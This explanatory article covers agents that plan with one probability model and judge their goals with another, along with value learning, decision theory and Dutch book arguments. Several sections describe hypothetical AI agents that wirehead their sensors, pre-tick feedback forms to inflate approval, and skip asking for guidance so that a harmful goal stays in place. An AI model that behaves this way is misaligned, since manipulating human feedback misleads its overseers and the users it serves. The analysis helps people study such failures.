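# Agents that plan with one model and judge their goals with another

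## The two models inside an agent and how they come to conflict

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a shopper, a chess program or a warehouse robot. Some agents are designed to infer their goal from evidence such as ratings, instructions or human behaviour. Such an agent has two sets of probabilities. Its planning model, P, predicts what its actions will cause, and its goal model, Q, uses evidence to estimate what the agent should want. Each model implies a forecast of the evidence the agent will see. If these forecasts differ, the agent may come to prefer actions that produce favourable evidence over actions that do any good.

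### Utility, reward and value learning

Theorists usually represent a goal as a utility function u, which assigns a number to each state of the world s, with higher numbers for better states. An agent rarely knows which state an action will lead to, so it multiplies the utility of each possible state by that state's probability and adds up the products. The sum is the action's expected utility. For example, an action with a 30% chance of leading to a state worth 10 and a 70% chance of leading to one worth 0 has an expected utility of 3. An agent that maximises expected utility would instead choose an action certain to lead to a state worth 4.

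The probabilities change as evidence arrives. The prior p(h) is the probability of a hypothesis h before the evidence e, and p(h | e) is its probability given e. Bayes' rule sets p(h | e) = p(h) × p(e | h) / p(e). The probability of h rises if p(e | h) is greater than p(e), the probability that the model as a whole gave the evidence, and falls if it is smaller.

Choosing the right utility function for a machine is difficult. Soares warns in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine would do what its program specifies, which could poorly match what its makers intended. Reinforcement learning avoids the need to specify a utility function. Instead, a person or a program judges how well things are going and sends the agent a number, the reward, which the agent tries to maximize. But the agent may find an easier way to get a high reward. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement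 Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) describe a chess player that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss and, once it is intelligent enough, alters its sensors so that they always report the maximum. Tampering with the signal that reports success instead of achieving success is called wireheading. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), distinguishes tampering with the function that computes the reward from tampering with that function's inputs.

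"Reward" has a second sense in this literature. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses "reward function" to mean a map from outcomes to numbers. The true reward function expresses the designer's preferences, which the agent does not know. A reward function in this sense serves as a utility function.

In value learning, the agent doesn't know the true utility function and treats the incoming signal as evidence about it. The signal can be a reward, a person's recommendation, or something the agent saw a person do. The agent assigns probabilities to candidate utility functions, updates them as evidence arrives, and tries to bring about states that score well under whichever candidate is correct.

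### The value of an action

Everitt and Hutter give a formula for what an action is worth to a value learner that acts once and receives one signal. They write B for the planning model and C for the goal model. With P and Q in their place, and with any kind of evidence in place of reward, the formula is

> V(a) = Σ P(s,e | a) Σ Q(u | s,e) u(s)

Here a is the action the agent is considering, s is a state it might lead to, e is the evidence about the goal that the agent would then receive, and u is a candidate goal, written as a utility function. The outer sum runs over every combination of s and e, and P(s,e | a) is the planning model's probability for that combination if the agent does a. The inner sum runs over the candidate goals. Q(u | s,e) is the goal model's probability that u is the right goal, given s and e, and u(s) is the value of s if u is right.

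The formula scores each future by the goal estimate that the agent will hold then. *Value learners and wireheading*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, explains why with the example of a drone that has to bring someone a sandwich and does not know whether that person is at home or at work. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1. If the drone scores its plans by its present even split, flying to either address is worth 0.5, and checking first is also worth 0.5, minus a small penalty for checking, so the drone never checks. If it scores plans by the estimate it will hold after checking, then checking first is worth 1 minus the penalty, so the drone checks and delivers the sandwich to the right address. Any sensible value learner needs this feature, but it also lets the agent's actions change the estimate used to score them, which makes the conflict possible.

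### Conservation of expected evidence

A Bayesian with a single model cannot expect to be talked into anything. Before she looks at the evidence, the average of the probabilities she might hold afterwards equals the probability she holds now. This is conservation of expected evidence, and for one model Q the proof takes two lines:

> Σ Q(e) Q(h | e) = Σ Q(h and e)
>
> = Q(h)

The first line uses the definition of conditional probability. The second holds because exactly one of the possible pieces of evidence will turn up, so the joint probabilities of h and each piece of evidence add up to the probability of h. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an entry in the LessWrong wiki, also gives the rule's names in statistics, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations. The rule still allows a lot of learning from a single test. For example, a test can move a probability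 from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, as long as the two outcomes are equally likely.

Now let P forecast the evidence while Q interprets it. By Bayes' rule, the average becomes

> Σ P(e | a) Q(h | e) = Q(h) × Σ Q(e | h) × P(e | a) / Q(e)

If the two models assign the same probabilities to the evidence, every ratio P(e | a) / Q(e) equals 1 and the right-hand side reduces to Q(h). Everitt and Hutter prove the corresponding result for their agent. If the probabilities differ, the right-hand side is no longer guaranteed to equal Q(h). Evidence that is more likely under P than under Q gets too much weight in the average, and since P's forecast depends on a, the agent can choose the action that shifts the average most.

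### The pre-ticked box

Suppose an online service uses a feedback form to estimate whether its user is satisfied. Its goal model, Q, assigns a prior of 0.5 to the user being satisfied, and a probability of 0.9 to a thumbs-up from a satisfied user and 0.1 to one from a dissatisfied user. By Bayes' rule, a thumbs-up raises the estimate to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, and a missing thumbs-up lowers it to 0.1. Under Q, the two outcomes are equally likely, so the expected estimate is 0.5, as conservation requires. To fit this into the value formula, suppose there are two candidate goals, one that assigns a value of 1 to what the agent delivered and one that assigns it 0. The inner sum is then Q's probability that the user is satisfied.

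The agent can also send out the form with the thumbs-up box already ticked. According to P, such a form comes back with a thumbs-up 95% of the time, whatever the user feels, so the expected estimate is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. An honest service that satisfies 70% of users earns a thumbs-up with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. Its expected estimate is 0.66 × 0.9 + 0.34 × 0.1 = 0.628, well below that of the pre-ticked form.

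| What the agent does | Chance of a thumbs-up, by P | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the pre-ticked form | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Satisfies 70% of users | 0.66 | 0.628 |
| Satisfies every user | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The bottom row is the worrying one because the agent would prefer the pre-ticked box even to a flawless service, since real people sometimes forget to tick. Neither model has to be bad at its own job for this to happen. P is right about pre-ticked forms, and Q may be right about forms that people fill in themselves. If Q also took account of the box, it would assign a thumbs-up the same 95% probability whether or not the user was satisfied. The tick would then carry no information, the estimate would stay at 0.5, and the agent would choose the honest service.

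Economists have studied a milder version of this mismatch between two people. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, ask what Anne should expect Bob to believe after both see a signal, when they start from different priors but agree on how the signal works. With only two possible states, Anne expects that Bob's belief will, on average, move towards hers but not past it. The honest service fits this result. Satisfaction is 0.7 under P and starts at 0.5 under Q, and the expected estimate of 0.628 falls in between. The bound doesn't apply to the box, because P and Q disagree about how the signal works. Even if P were certain that no user is satisfied, the expected estimate would still be 0.86.

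The forecasts can also disagree without any tampering. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, imagines an agent that can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It is evenly split on whether it should value cake or death, and it may ask for guidance. From earlier observations, it has worked out that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will value only cake, bake one, and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its estimate stays at an even split and three deaths score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask and causes the deaths. P gives the answer "cake" a probability of 1, while Q stays at 0.5 until the agent hears the answer. Armstrong compares conservation of expected evidence with Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which says roughly that an agent that knows what its future probabilities will be should hold them already. Armstrong's counterpart for goals,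 conservation of expected ethics, requires that no action change the expected probability of any candidate goal.

### Wrong maps and open questions

An agent with a single false model has a different problem. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a pizza drone with a friendly goal and a bad map. The map labels a highway as the delivery address, so the drone sets the pizza down in traffic. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) precisely defines a dangerous error of this sort. It calls a model of the environment exploitable if the model ranks one policy (a rule that maps situations to actions) strictly above another when the true ranking is strictly the reverse. The paper proves that, over the set of all policies, including ones that change with time, a model is unexploitable only if it reproduces the true ranking exactly, except in degenerate cases where all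 policies rank equally.

That result is severe, but it concerns a gap between a model and the world, which the agent cannot detect from the inside and which better data can narrow. With the pre-ticked box, P is already correct, and the gap is between two sets of numbers that the agent holds. This gap would remain even if the agent knew exactly what every action does. Improving P alone may make things worse, because the agent can then find more boxes to tick.

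Uncertainty about the goal does not cause this problem by itself. The sandwich drone does not know where to fly, but it can use one joint set of probabilities both to plan and to estimate its goal, and then conservation holds. Checking the address may change its estimate a lot, but no action moves the estimate in a chosen direction on average. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a learning process uninfluenceable if it only discovers facts that the agent's actions cannot change. For example, if two parents already agree on the right career for their child, the child cannot change the answer by choosing which parent to ask.

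### Where the conflict comes from

Two conflicting models often result from separate training, without anyone deciding to build them that way. Armstrong and colleagues observe that learning a reward function and optimising for it are typically different processes, usually at different stages. In their notation, ξ is the agent's prior over environments, and ρ is the process that turns a history of actions and observations into probabilities over reward functions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* describes a common way to build the goal model, familiar from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Engineers fit a neural network to people's choices between alternatives, then infer a stand-in reward function from the fitted network. The paper assumes that, given the designer's true preferences, this stand-in is independent of the environment in which the agent will act.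 On that assumption, the stand-in doesn't reflect which forms in that environment have boxes already ticked. Armstrong and colleagues add that if the agent keeps learning its reward function while maximising it, human feedback becomes a target for optimisation.

A goal model can also leave out the agent's own influence on the evidence. In Everitt and Hutter's goal model, an observed reward of 1 implies that the state is worth 1, which holds only while the sensors work. They say a designer might accept this because the alternative is to specify how each state of the world distorts the signal, which they fear is too hard in most contexts.

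Some designers deliberately give an agent two models that disagree. *Value learners and wireheading* proposes an agent that predicts changes to its own values with a model in which its actions have no influence on those changes. The post says this model "doesn't have to be right, it just has to exist", but concedes that the arrangement looks like "weird doublethink", since the agent could otherwise expect its actions to influence its values. An agent that forecasts its evidence with this model expects to gain nothing by tampering with that evidence, so the safeguard against tampering depends on which of the two models does the forecasting.

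Finally, a goal may be defined in terms of an older model of the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers agents whose goals refer to the states or objects in their model of the environment. If such an agent replaces that model with a better one, the original goal may no longer be well defined. The feedback service could have this problem too. Suppose its designers built the goal model when every form was on paper and users made every tick by hand. The planning model has since learned to distinguish ticks that users make from ticks that the web page supplies, but the goal model still puts both in one category.

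## When conflicting models amount to one agent with a different goal

An agent that predicts with P and judges with Q may seem confused, but it often chooses exactly as an agent with P alone and a different utility function would. The argument takes one line of algebra. Let x be a fact the agent is unsure of, and let u(a,x) be the utility of doing a if x is true. As long as P(x) is never zero,

> Σ Q(x) u(a,x) = Σ P(x) [Q(x) / P(x)] u(a,x)

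The left side is the score of action a for an agent that judges by Q. The right side is the action's score for an agent that believes P and multiplies its utility in each case x by Q(x)/P(x). The scores match for every action, so the two agents make the same choices. If Q(x) is three times P(x), the second agent cares three times as much about what happens in case x.

### Doubling the odds of an event

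Armstrong's 2015 post *Utility vs Probability* uses this exchange between probability and utility to shape how an AI acts. Armstrong wants the AI to act as if some event X had twice its real odds, but worries that a false belief may not be stable. The post therefore leaves the AI's probabilities unchanged and doubles the utility of everything that happens if X occurs.

Suppose a program decides what a kiosk should stock tomorrow, and X is a street fair that may or may not take place.

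| Stock | Payoff if fair | Payoff if no fair | Score at even odds | Score at 2:1 odds on the fair | Score at even odds, fair payoffs doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold drinks | 6 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Newspapers | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3.67 | 5.5 |

At even odds the program stocks newspapers. It switches to drinks if someone doubles either the odds of the fair or the payoffs at the fair. Each score in the last column is 1.5 times the score in the column before, so the same choice scores higher in both.

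In the comments, a reader challenged Armstrong to describe a situation in which the two changes lead to different outcomes, arguing that otherwise one can hardly be dangerous and the other safe. Armstrong first replied that an AI that believes it is in an impossible world seems more dangerous than one that believes it can't improve or worsen its world. He then admitted that his real reason was that all the false-belief proposals he had heard of seemed to fail. He later added that anyone who changes one probability must also adjust every related one, while a change of utility is automatically consistent. The reader answered that the usual method, multiplying the probability of every world in which X is true, is also consistent and has the same effect as observing evidence for X. That seems right, and Armstrong conceded that changing a prior might be equivalent. But the equivalence depends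 on conditions that real agents often don't meet.

### Where the exchange breaks down

P must not give zero probability to anything that Q allows. If the kiosk's planning model rules out the fair, the program ignores the fair however large its payoffs, because any finite number times zero is zero. If instead Q rules out the fair and P doesn't, the equivalence still holds, because the weight is zero and the second agent doesn't care what happens at fairs. In *Expected Utility in 3D*, Baccelli (2021) proves more generally that other probabilities can reproduce an agent's choices, with suitable utilities, only if they are positive wherever the agent's own probabilities are.

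The agent must also be unable to affect X. Suppose the kiosk has already stocked newspapers, which sell worse at fairs, and the program can lobby the council at no cost, raising the chance of the fair from 0.5 to 0.9. A program that believed in doubled odds would not lobby, because its score would fall from 3.67 to 3.11. If fair payoffs were doubled instead, newspapers would earn 6 at a fair and 5 otherwise, so the program would lobby to raise its score from 5.5 to 5.9. The factor of 1.5 in the table depends on the chance of the fair. When the program can change that chance, the factor differs between actions and no longer cancels.

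The result now also depends on where the utility scale has its zero. Subtracting 10 from every payoff makes no difference to the original program. But if someone subtracts 10 before doubling, newspapers earn −14 at a fair and −5 otherwise, which gives the program an incentive to prevent the fair. In the post, Armstrong points out that moving the zero before doubling amounts to adding a constant to the worlds where X happens and not to the others. Designers choose that constant deliberately in some methods for making an agent ignore an event.

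Finally, the weights must not change as evidence arrives. After evidence e, Bayes' rule gives

> Q(x | e) / P(x | e) = [Q(x) / P(x)] × [Q(e | x) / P(e | x)] × [P(e) / Q(e)]

The last factor is the same for every x, so it doesn't affect choices. The middle factor equals 1 if the two models assign the same probability to the evidence in each case. This holds for the honest feedback service, where P and Q give the same probabilities of a user ticking the box. But on a pre-ticked form, a tick is equally likely from any user under P, and nine times as likely from a satisfied user as from a dissatisfied one under Q. Each tick therefore multiplies the weight of "satisfied" relative to "dissatisfied" by nine, so no fixed set of weights on satisfaction can match the changing ratio.

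The same condition separates a false belief from an odd goal. Suppose one agent suspects that a fair coin is biased and gives heads a probability of 2/3. Another knows that the coin is fair but cares twice as much about what happens if it lands heads. At first they bet alike. After a thousand tosses with about as many heads as tails, the first agent has corrected its belief and bets at nearly even odds, while the second still bets as if heads had a probability of 2/3 because more data doesn't change its goal.

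A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *Utility vs Probability* asks what happens if utility may depend only on the outcome, such as winning or losing a bet, and not on which world produced it. The exchange then works in general only if the actions' effects on outcomes differ enough from world to world (the matrix of those effects must be right-invertible). Each world adds an equation and each outcome adds only one unknown, so having more worlds than outcomes usually leaves no solution. The commenter mistakenly expects the opposite, that the condition will hold in most practical cases because there will be more possible worlds than outcomes. For example, an agent that gives heads a probability of 2/3 and may bet on either side of the coin prefers to bet on heads. An agent that gives heads a probability of 1/2 and cares only about winning is indifferent, however much it values winning.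 To imitate the first agent, it has to value a win on heads more than a win on tails.

The same comment shows that a change of goal can't always be expressed as a change of belief. If two utility functions recommend different actions in some world, no change of belief can turn one agent into the other, unless the agent gives that world zero probability. Probabilities are never negative, so changing them can affect how much a world counts but not which action is better there. This also limits how strange the new goal can be, because an action that is better whatever x turns out to be still scores higher as long as the conditions hold.

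### Why choices do not reveal beliefs

Decision theorists encountered this exchange much earlier, as an obstacle to measuring what people believe. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives a probability for each event and a utility for each prize from a person's preferences between bets, provided those preferences satisfy certain axioms. The probabilities are unique only on the assumption that a prize has the same utility whichever event occurs. Aumann's *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, published in 1987, challenged that assumption with the case of a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation.

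In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) supposes that the husband is a surgeon and his wife wants his professional opinion of her chances, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the operation. He thinks success and failure equally likely, but he will enjoy money half as much if she dies. A given prize is therefore worth twice as much to him if she survives, and he bets as if her chance of survival were 2/3. His preferences satisfy all of Savage's axioms, so the theorist cannot tell from his bets that 2/3 is not what he believes. If nothing would matter to him after her death, the theorist would conclude that he considers her death impossible.

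Savage replied that the example misdescribes the prizes, because "$50 and the operation has failed" is a different prize from "$50 and the operation has succeeded". Baccelli objects that Savage's method then needs the husband's preferences about impossible bets, such as one that pays "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if it fails. The reply also rules out by definition every case in which utility depends on the state, including ordinary ones in insurance economics, where the value of money varies with health. Baccelli prefers a method due to Edi Karni and David Schmeidler. They ask the husband to compare imaginary lotteries with stated chances of survival, which reveals his utilities without involving his own beliefs. We can then work out his beliefs from his real bets. But nobody can offer him a choice between different chances of his wife's survival, so the method needs more than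 observed choices.

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane drew attention to the general problem in 1990. As Baccelli explains, the algebra allows an observer to attribute the same probabilities, such as equal probabilities for all states, to everyone who obeys Savage's axioms, and to attribute every difference between them to utility. This changes the attributed desires less than the attributed beliefs, because multiplying the utilities in a state by a positive weight preserves the order of the prizes within that state and the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

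Drèze and Karni argued that beliefs can be recovered if the bettor can influence the event, as a manager can influence an employee's promotion. Baccelli (2019) replies in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* that such influence is not enough in general, and the 2021 paper gives a numerical example. A bet pays 49, 25 or 1 in three states with probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. Someone whose utility equals the amount of money finds the bet worth 25. Someone else can shift the probabilities to 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35, but the effort changes their utility for an amount m to √m. Their expected utility is (12 × 7 + 17 × 5 + 6 × 1)/35 = 5, which is their utility for 25. The two people value the bet equally, so we can't tell from its price which of them has influence.

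A rival framework, due to Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, lets actions change the chances of states from the start. It treats acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions, a convention that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* also follows. Each proposition X has a probability P(X) and a desirability V(X). If the scale gives a certain truth a desirability of 0, the pair

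> P′(X) = P(X) (1 + cV(X))  and  V′(X) = V(X) / (1 + cV(X))

ranks all propositions in the same order as P and V do, for any c that keeps 1 + cV(X) positive. With c = 1/3, a proposition with probability 1/2 and desirability 1 becomes one with probability 2/3 and desirability 3/4. The agent now looks like an optimist who enjoys good news less. This exchange works even if the agent can affect X, but the weights must rise or fall in step with desirability, so it can't double the odds of an arbitrary event such as the street fair.

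### A single reward over whole histories

The pre-ticked box breaks two of the conditions, since the agent can affect the evidence and the two models disagree about what the evidence means. The agent still has a single goal, but that goal has to cover the evidence as well as the state. In the value formula for a value learner, the inner sum doesn't depend on the action once s and e are fixed. It can therefore have a name of its own:

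> U(s,e) = Σ Q(u | s,e) u(s)
>
> V(a) = Σ P(s,e | a) U(s,e)

The second line is ordinary expected utility, with one set of probabilities, P, and one utility function, U. Armstrong and colleagues do the same for an agent that acts many times. They average the candidate reward functions, weighting each by the probability that the learning process assigns it at the end of a complete history of actions and observations. The result is a composite reward, a single number for each history, and the agent maximises its expected value. This works for any learning process, even one that is easy to manipulate. For the feedback service, the composite reward is 0.9 for a history with a thumbs-up and 0.1 for one without, so the service consistently pursues thumbs-ups.

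Such an agent can act in ways that look irrational. In another example from the same paper, a child chooses between banking, worth 10 under the banker's reward function, and medicine, worth 1 under the doctor's. The mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1. The child asks her anyway and scores 10 − 1 = 9, against 1 for asking the father, even though asking her is worse under both reward functions. This choice maximizes the composite reward, which is 9 for the history where the child asks the mother and 1 for the other.

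This is why the complaint against a manipulating agent concerns its purpose. Its designers wanted it to find out what the user values, but it maximises something else. A company that only wanted thumbs-ups would have no complaint, and could have written the service's composite reward deliberately. Armstrong and colleagues note that nobody can tell from the composite reward alone whether the learning process behind it is riggable, meaning that the agent's actions can change the process's expected result. They therefore assess the learning process and leave aside whether the agent's reward function or behaviour is flawed.

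### How much the coherence is worth

This kind of coherence is easy to achieve. As a commenter on *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* observes, any policy fits any set of beliefs if the values are convoluted enough. For example, a utility function can assign 1 to every history in which the agent follows its policy and 0 to all others. Calling an agent incoherent is therefore a meaningful objection only if something limits what its utility may depend on.

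Suppose the designers insist that only users' satisfaction may count. Among honest services, the agent prefers one that satisfies every user to one that satisfies 70%, so it values satisfaction. But it also prefers a pre-ticked form that satisfies nobody to the service that satisfies everyone. No utility function over satisfaction alone can produce both preferences. The agent is coherent if ticks may also count, and only the designers' purpose rules them out.

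The composite reward also requires the agent to score each history by the estimate it will hold at the end. An agent that plans by its current estimate gets a new utility function whenever that estimate changes. Suppose Armstrong's cake-or-death agent plans this way and knows it will hear the answer "cake" tomorrow whatever it does. Today its even split between the two answers favours the deaths, so it would spend resources to commit itself to them. Tomorrow it will value only the cake, so it would spend more to cancel the commitment. Armstrong traces the motive for manipulation to this conflict between learning future values and following current ones. The charge of incoherence is fair here even if utility may depend on the whole history, because the agent spends resources twice and ends up where it would have been had it done nothing.

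## How others can profit from an agent with two sets of probabilities

An agent with two probabilities for the same event may put two prices on the same bet, and anyone who can trade at both prices can take its money. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of bets that an agent would accept individually but that together lose it money whatever happens. For example, suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker who sells them both tickets takes in $1.20 and pays out $1.

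The idea goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the two theorems behind it. Both treat the price an agent considers fair for a $1 ticket on an event as the agent's probability for that event. If these prices violate the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees that one side loses money. If they obey the axioms, no finite set of bets does. The bookmaker has to know the agent's prices but needs no inside information about the weather.

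### Two prices and one account

Suppose a program runs a café. Its planning model, P, gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7. Its goal model, Q, contains a separate forecast because what customers want depends on the weather. That forecast gives rain a probability of 0.4. The program uses P to buy insurance against rain and Q to price a promotion that pays customers if it rains. A trader charges the café $0.65 for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, which the café buys as insurance, and pays $0.45 for an identical ticket through the promotion. The two payouts cancel, so the trader keeps $0.20 whether or not it rains.

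| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket the café bought for $0.65 | +$0.35 | −$0.65 |
| Ticket the café sold for $0.45 | −$0.55 | +$0.45 |
| Total | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

Each trade is worth 5 cents to the café according to the model used to price it, but the café is certain to lose 20 cents on the two together. The trader can repeat them as long as the café keeps both prices. A trader who bargained harder could take almost 30 cents a ticket, the gap between the two probabilities.

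Neither model violates the axioms, so neither could lose this way alone. The philosopher David Christensen described the problem in 1991 as a "double agent" Dutch book. *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures* (Miller, 2022) discusses his example of a husband and his more pessimistic wife, who disagree about the weather. A bookmaker can place bets with each of them that are certain to drain their joint bank account. If they kept separate accounts, one of them would make money.

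### Betting against a later self

A trader can also exploit one person whose probabilities change predictably. Christensen pointed out that this has the same structure as the double-agent book, with the person's later self in place of the spouse. The best-known version works against anyone who plans to update by a rule other than conditionalization, the rule of adopting p(h | e) as the new probability of h after learning e. Teller (1973) published the argument in *Conditionalization and observation* and credited it entirely to David Lewis.

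The feedback service with the pre-ticked box is open to this strategy if it prices bets by P before it sees the form and by Q afterwards. Suppose it satisfies 70% of its users and sends them all pre-ticked forms. Under P, a tick carries no information, so the probability of satisfaction is 0.7 with or without one. But once a form comes back ticked, the service will adopt Q's estimate of 0.9. A trader who knows this can offer three bets:

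1. Before the form goes out, the trader pays the service $0.70 for a ticket that pays $1 if the user is satisfied. The deal is off if the form comes back without a tick.
2. At the same time, they make a side bet. The trader pays the service $0.01 if the form comes back ticked, and the service pays the trader $0.19 if it doesn't. This is fair by P, since 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.05 × 0.19.
3. If the form comes back ticked, the trader sells the ticket back for $0.90, which is fair by Q.

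| | Ticked | Not ticked |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of the ticket | +$0.70 | $0 |
| Side bet | +$0.01 | −$0.19 |
| Repurchase of the ticket | −$0.90 | $0 |
| Total | −$0.19 | −$0.19 |

The service has its ticket back, so it doesn't matter whether the user is satisfied. The side bet only spreads the loss so that the service also loses when no tick arrives. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, gives the general formula. The sure loss is d times the difference between r and n, where d is the probability of the evidence, n is the present probability of the hypothesis given that evidence, and r is the probability the agent will assign to the hypothesis after seeing the evidence. Here the loss is 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. If r is smaller than n, the trader reverses every bet. The proof assumes that the agent can't be mistaken about what evidence it has received.

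### Should the agent trust its later self?

Van Fraassen used the same three bets in 1984 to defend the reflection principle. Stated exactly, the principle requires that

> P(A | my later probability for A will be r) = r

The service violates it. Given that its later estimate will be 0.9, its present probability that the user is satisfied is 0.7.

Raising the 0.7 to fix this would be a mistake. Christensen imagines a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. A woman who knows she is about to take LSQ will soon be 99% sure that she can fly, but she shouldn't believe it now. William Talbott gives a more ordinary example that involves forgetting. Someone eating spaghetti tonight may expect that she will eventually forget the meal and give only a 10% probability to having eaten spaghetti tonight, because 10% of her dinners are spaghetti. That doesn't give her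 a reason to doubt now that she is eating spaghetti.

Briggs concludes that the reflection principle should apply only to an agent who is certain that it will update by conditionalization and that its evidence will be true. For such an agent, the principle follows from the axioms of probability, given some idealizing assumptions. Briggs therefore thinks that the Dutch book against a wrong updating rule reveals incoherence, while the one against violating reflection reveals only self-doubt, which may be justified.

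*Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) supports a similar division. It argues that once we stop assuming that agents are infallible in certain ways, someone who violates reflection but updates by conditionalization does not face a sure loss, while someone who uses another updating rule still does. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* also rejects the Dutch book argument for reflection, but leaves open whether the one for conditionalization works.

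The service therefore goes wrong by switching to Q. P correctly treats the later estimate as unreliable, just as the woman is right to distrust what she will believe on LSQ. Designers could prevent the sure loss by changing P so that a pre-ticked box counts as real evidence of satisfaction, but P would then be inaccurate about the box.

### Causal decision theory and the two boxes

Some philosophers think that agents who follow causal decision theory, a leading account of rational choice, are exposed to similar losses. These agents judge an option by what it would cause, holding fixed whatever they can't affect. Under the rival theory, evidential decision theory, agents judge an option by what they would expect if they learned that they had chosen it. The two theories can disagree when someone has predicted the choice, because the choice is evidence about the prediction but can't change it.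 An agent following the causal theory may then evaluate an option with probabilities that differ from its own probabilities conditional on choosing that option.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a sales scheme that exploits this difference. A buyer may purchase one of two boxes for $1, or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Both parties believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer cannot randomise.

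Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, box 1 and box 2. Box 1 contains money unless she predicted box 1, so it contains money with probability p₀ + p₂. Box 2 contains money with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. The buyer can't change yesterday's prediction, so under causal decision theory that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 to the buyer, who should therefore make a purchase. But whichever box the buyer takes has only a 25% chance of containing money, so the expected result is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, while declining both boxes costs nothing. The buyer will accept this second calculation as soon as it has paid.

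So far the buyer loses money only on average. The seller can make the loss certain by approaching the buyer on Monday and offering to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. She made her prediction on Sunday, and the buyer can't commit itself on Monday to declining the boxes. The buyer treats its Tuesday purchase like any other future event and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so it pays to cancel. It could have kept its money by refusing both offers. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the buyer needs to follow the causal theory only on Tuesday. An evidential decision theorist who foresaw that purchase would also pay on Monday.

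Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, has a related argument that uses a side bet. It applies to any action whose causal and evidential values differ, as long as the agent gives the action some probability beforehand. Suppose the buyer of boxes is sure it will take one box and thinks itself equally likely to take either. For box 1, the causal value is then $0.50 and the evidential value is −$0.25. Just before the choice, a bookmaker offers a side bet for $0.20. If the buyer takes box 1, the bet pays it $1.50 if the box is empty and costs it $1.50 if the box is full. If the buyer takes box 2, the bet is void. Given that the buyer takes box 1, the bet is worth 0.75 × $1.50 − 0.25 × $1.50 = $0.75. The buyer gives itself a 50% chance of taking box 1, so it expects $0.375 from the bet and accepts.

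While the buyer is choosing a box, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for $0.10. The buyer now uses its causal probabilities, under which box 1 is as likely to be full as empty. The bet is therefore worth nothing if the buyer takes box 1, and it is void if the buyer takes box 2. The buyer sells, and loses $0.10 whichever box it takes. The bookmaker uses only numbers that the buyer also knows.

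Demski concludes from this that the two values should agree, but does not conclude that evidential decision theory is correct. The argument assumes that the bets don't change what the agent is likely to do, and the possible loss approaches zero as the probability of the action does. A defender of the causal theory can object that it is a rule for choosing and was never meant to supply beliefs. That is a fair point about the theory, but the buyer still sells for less than it paid.

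Defenders can also deny that anyone could predict them well enough, but the seller only needs to do slightly better than chance. If she correctly predicts which box the buyer will take 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the other one. The buyer values its preferred box at $1.05 or more, but the box it takes is worth 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.945 on average. Anyone with the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly. Tossing a coin would defeat the original scheme, but the seller could empty both boxes if she sees the buyer toss one.

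Changing the decision theory helps more. An agent that sticks to the policy it would have chosen in advance doesn't pay on Monday, though it still buys a box if the seller makes only the Tuesday offer. An agent that considers several probability distributions and judges each box by the worst of them declines both boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that orthodox causal decision theory needs substantial changes.

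### Defences for an agent made of two models

The easiest way to avoid a Dutch book is to refuse the bets. Christensen (1996) notes a common complaint that there are no clever bookmakers who know our degrees of belief and can compel us to bet. An inconsistent agent might also meet someone who gives it a sure gain. The café would profit from a customer who bought a rain ticket at $0.75 from the part that uses P and sold one at $0.35 to the part that uses Q. But a café with a single probability of 0.55 would make both trades too, so the café earns nothing extra from the disagreement. Alan Hájek, who raised the problem of sure gains, solves it by letting agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

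Refusing is harder for an agent made of separate parts. Each of the café's trades is favorable under the model used to make it, so another component would have to detect that the trades are connected by comparing the two models' prices before every trade. That component could then simply impose one price. A program that has to buy and sell also can't refuse all bets.

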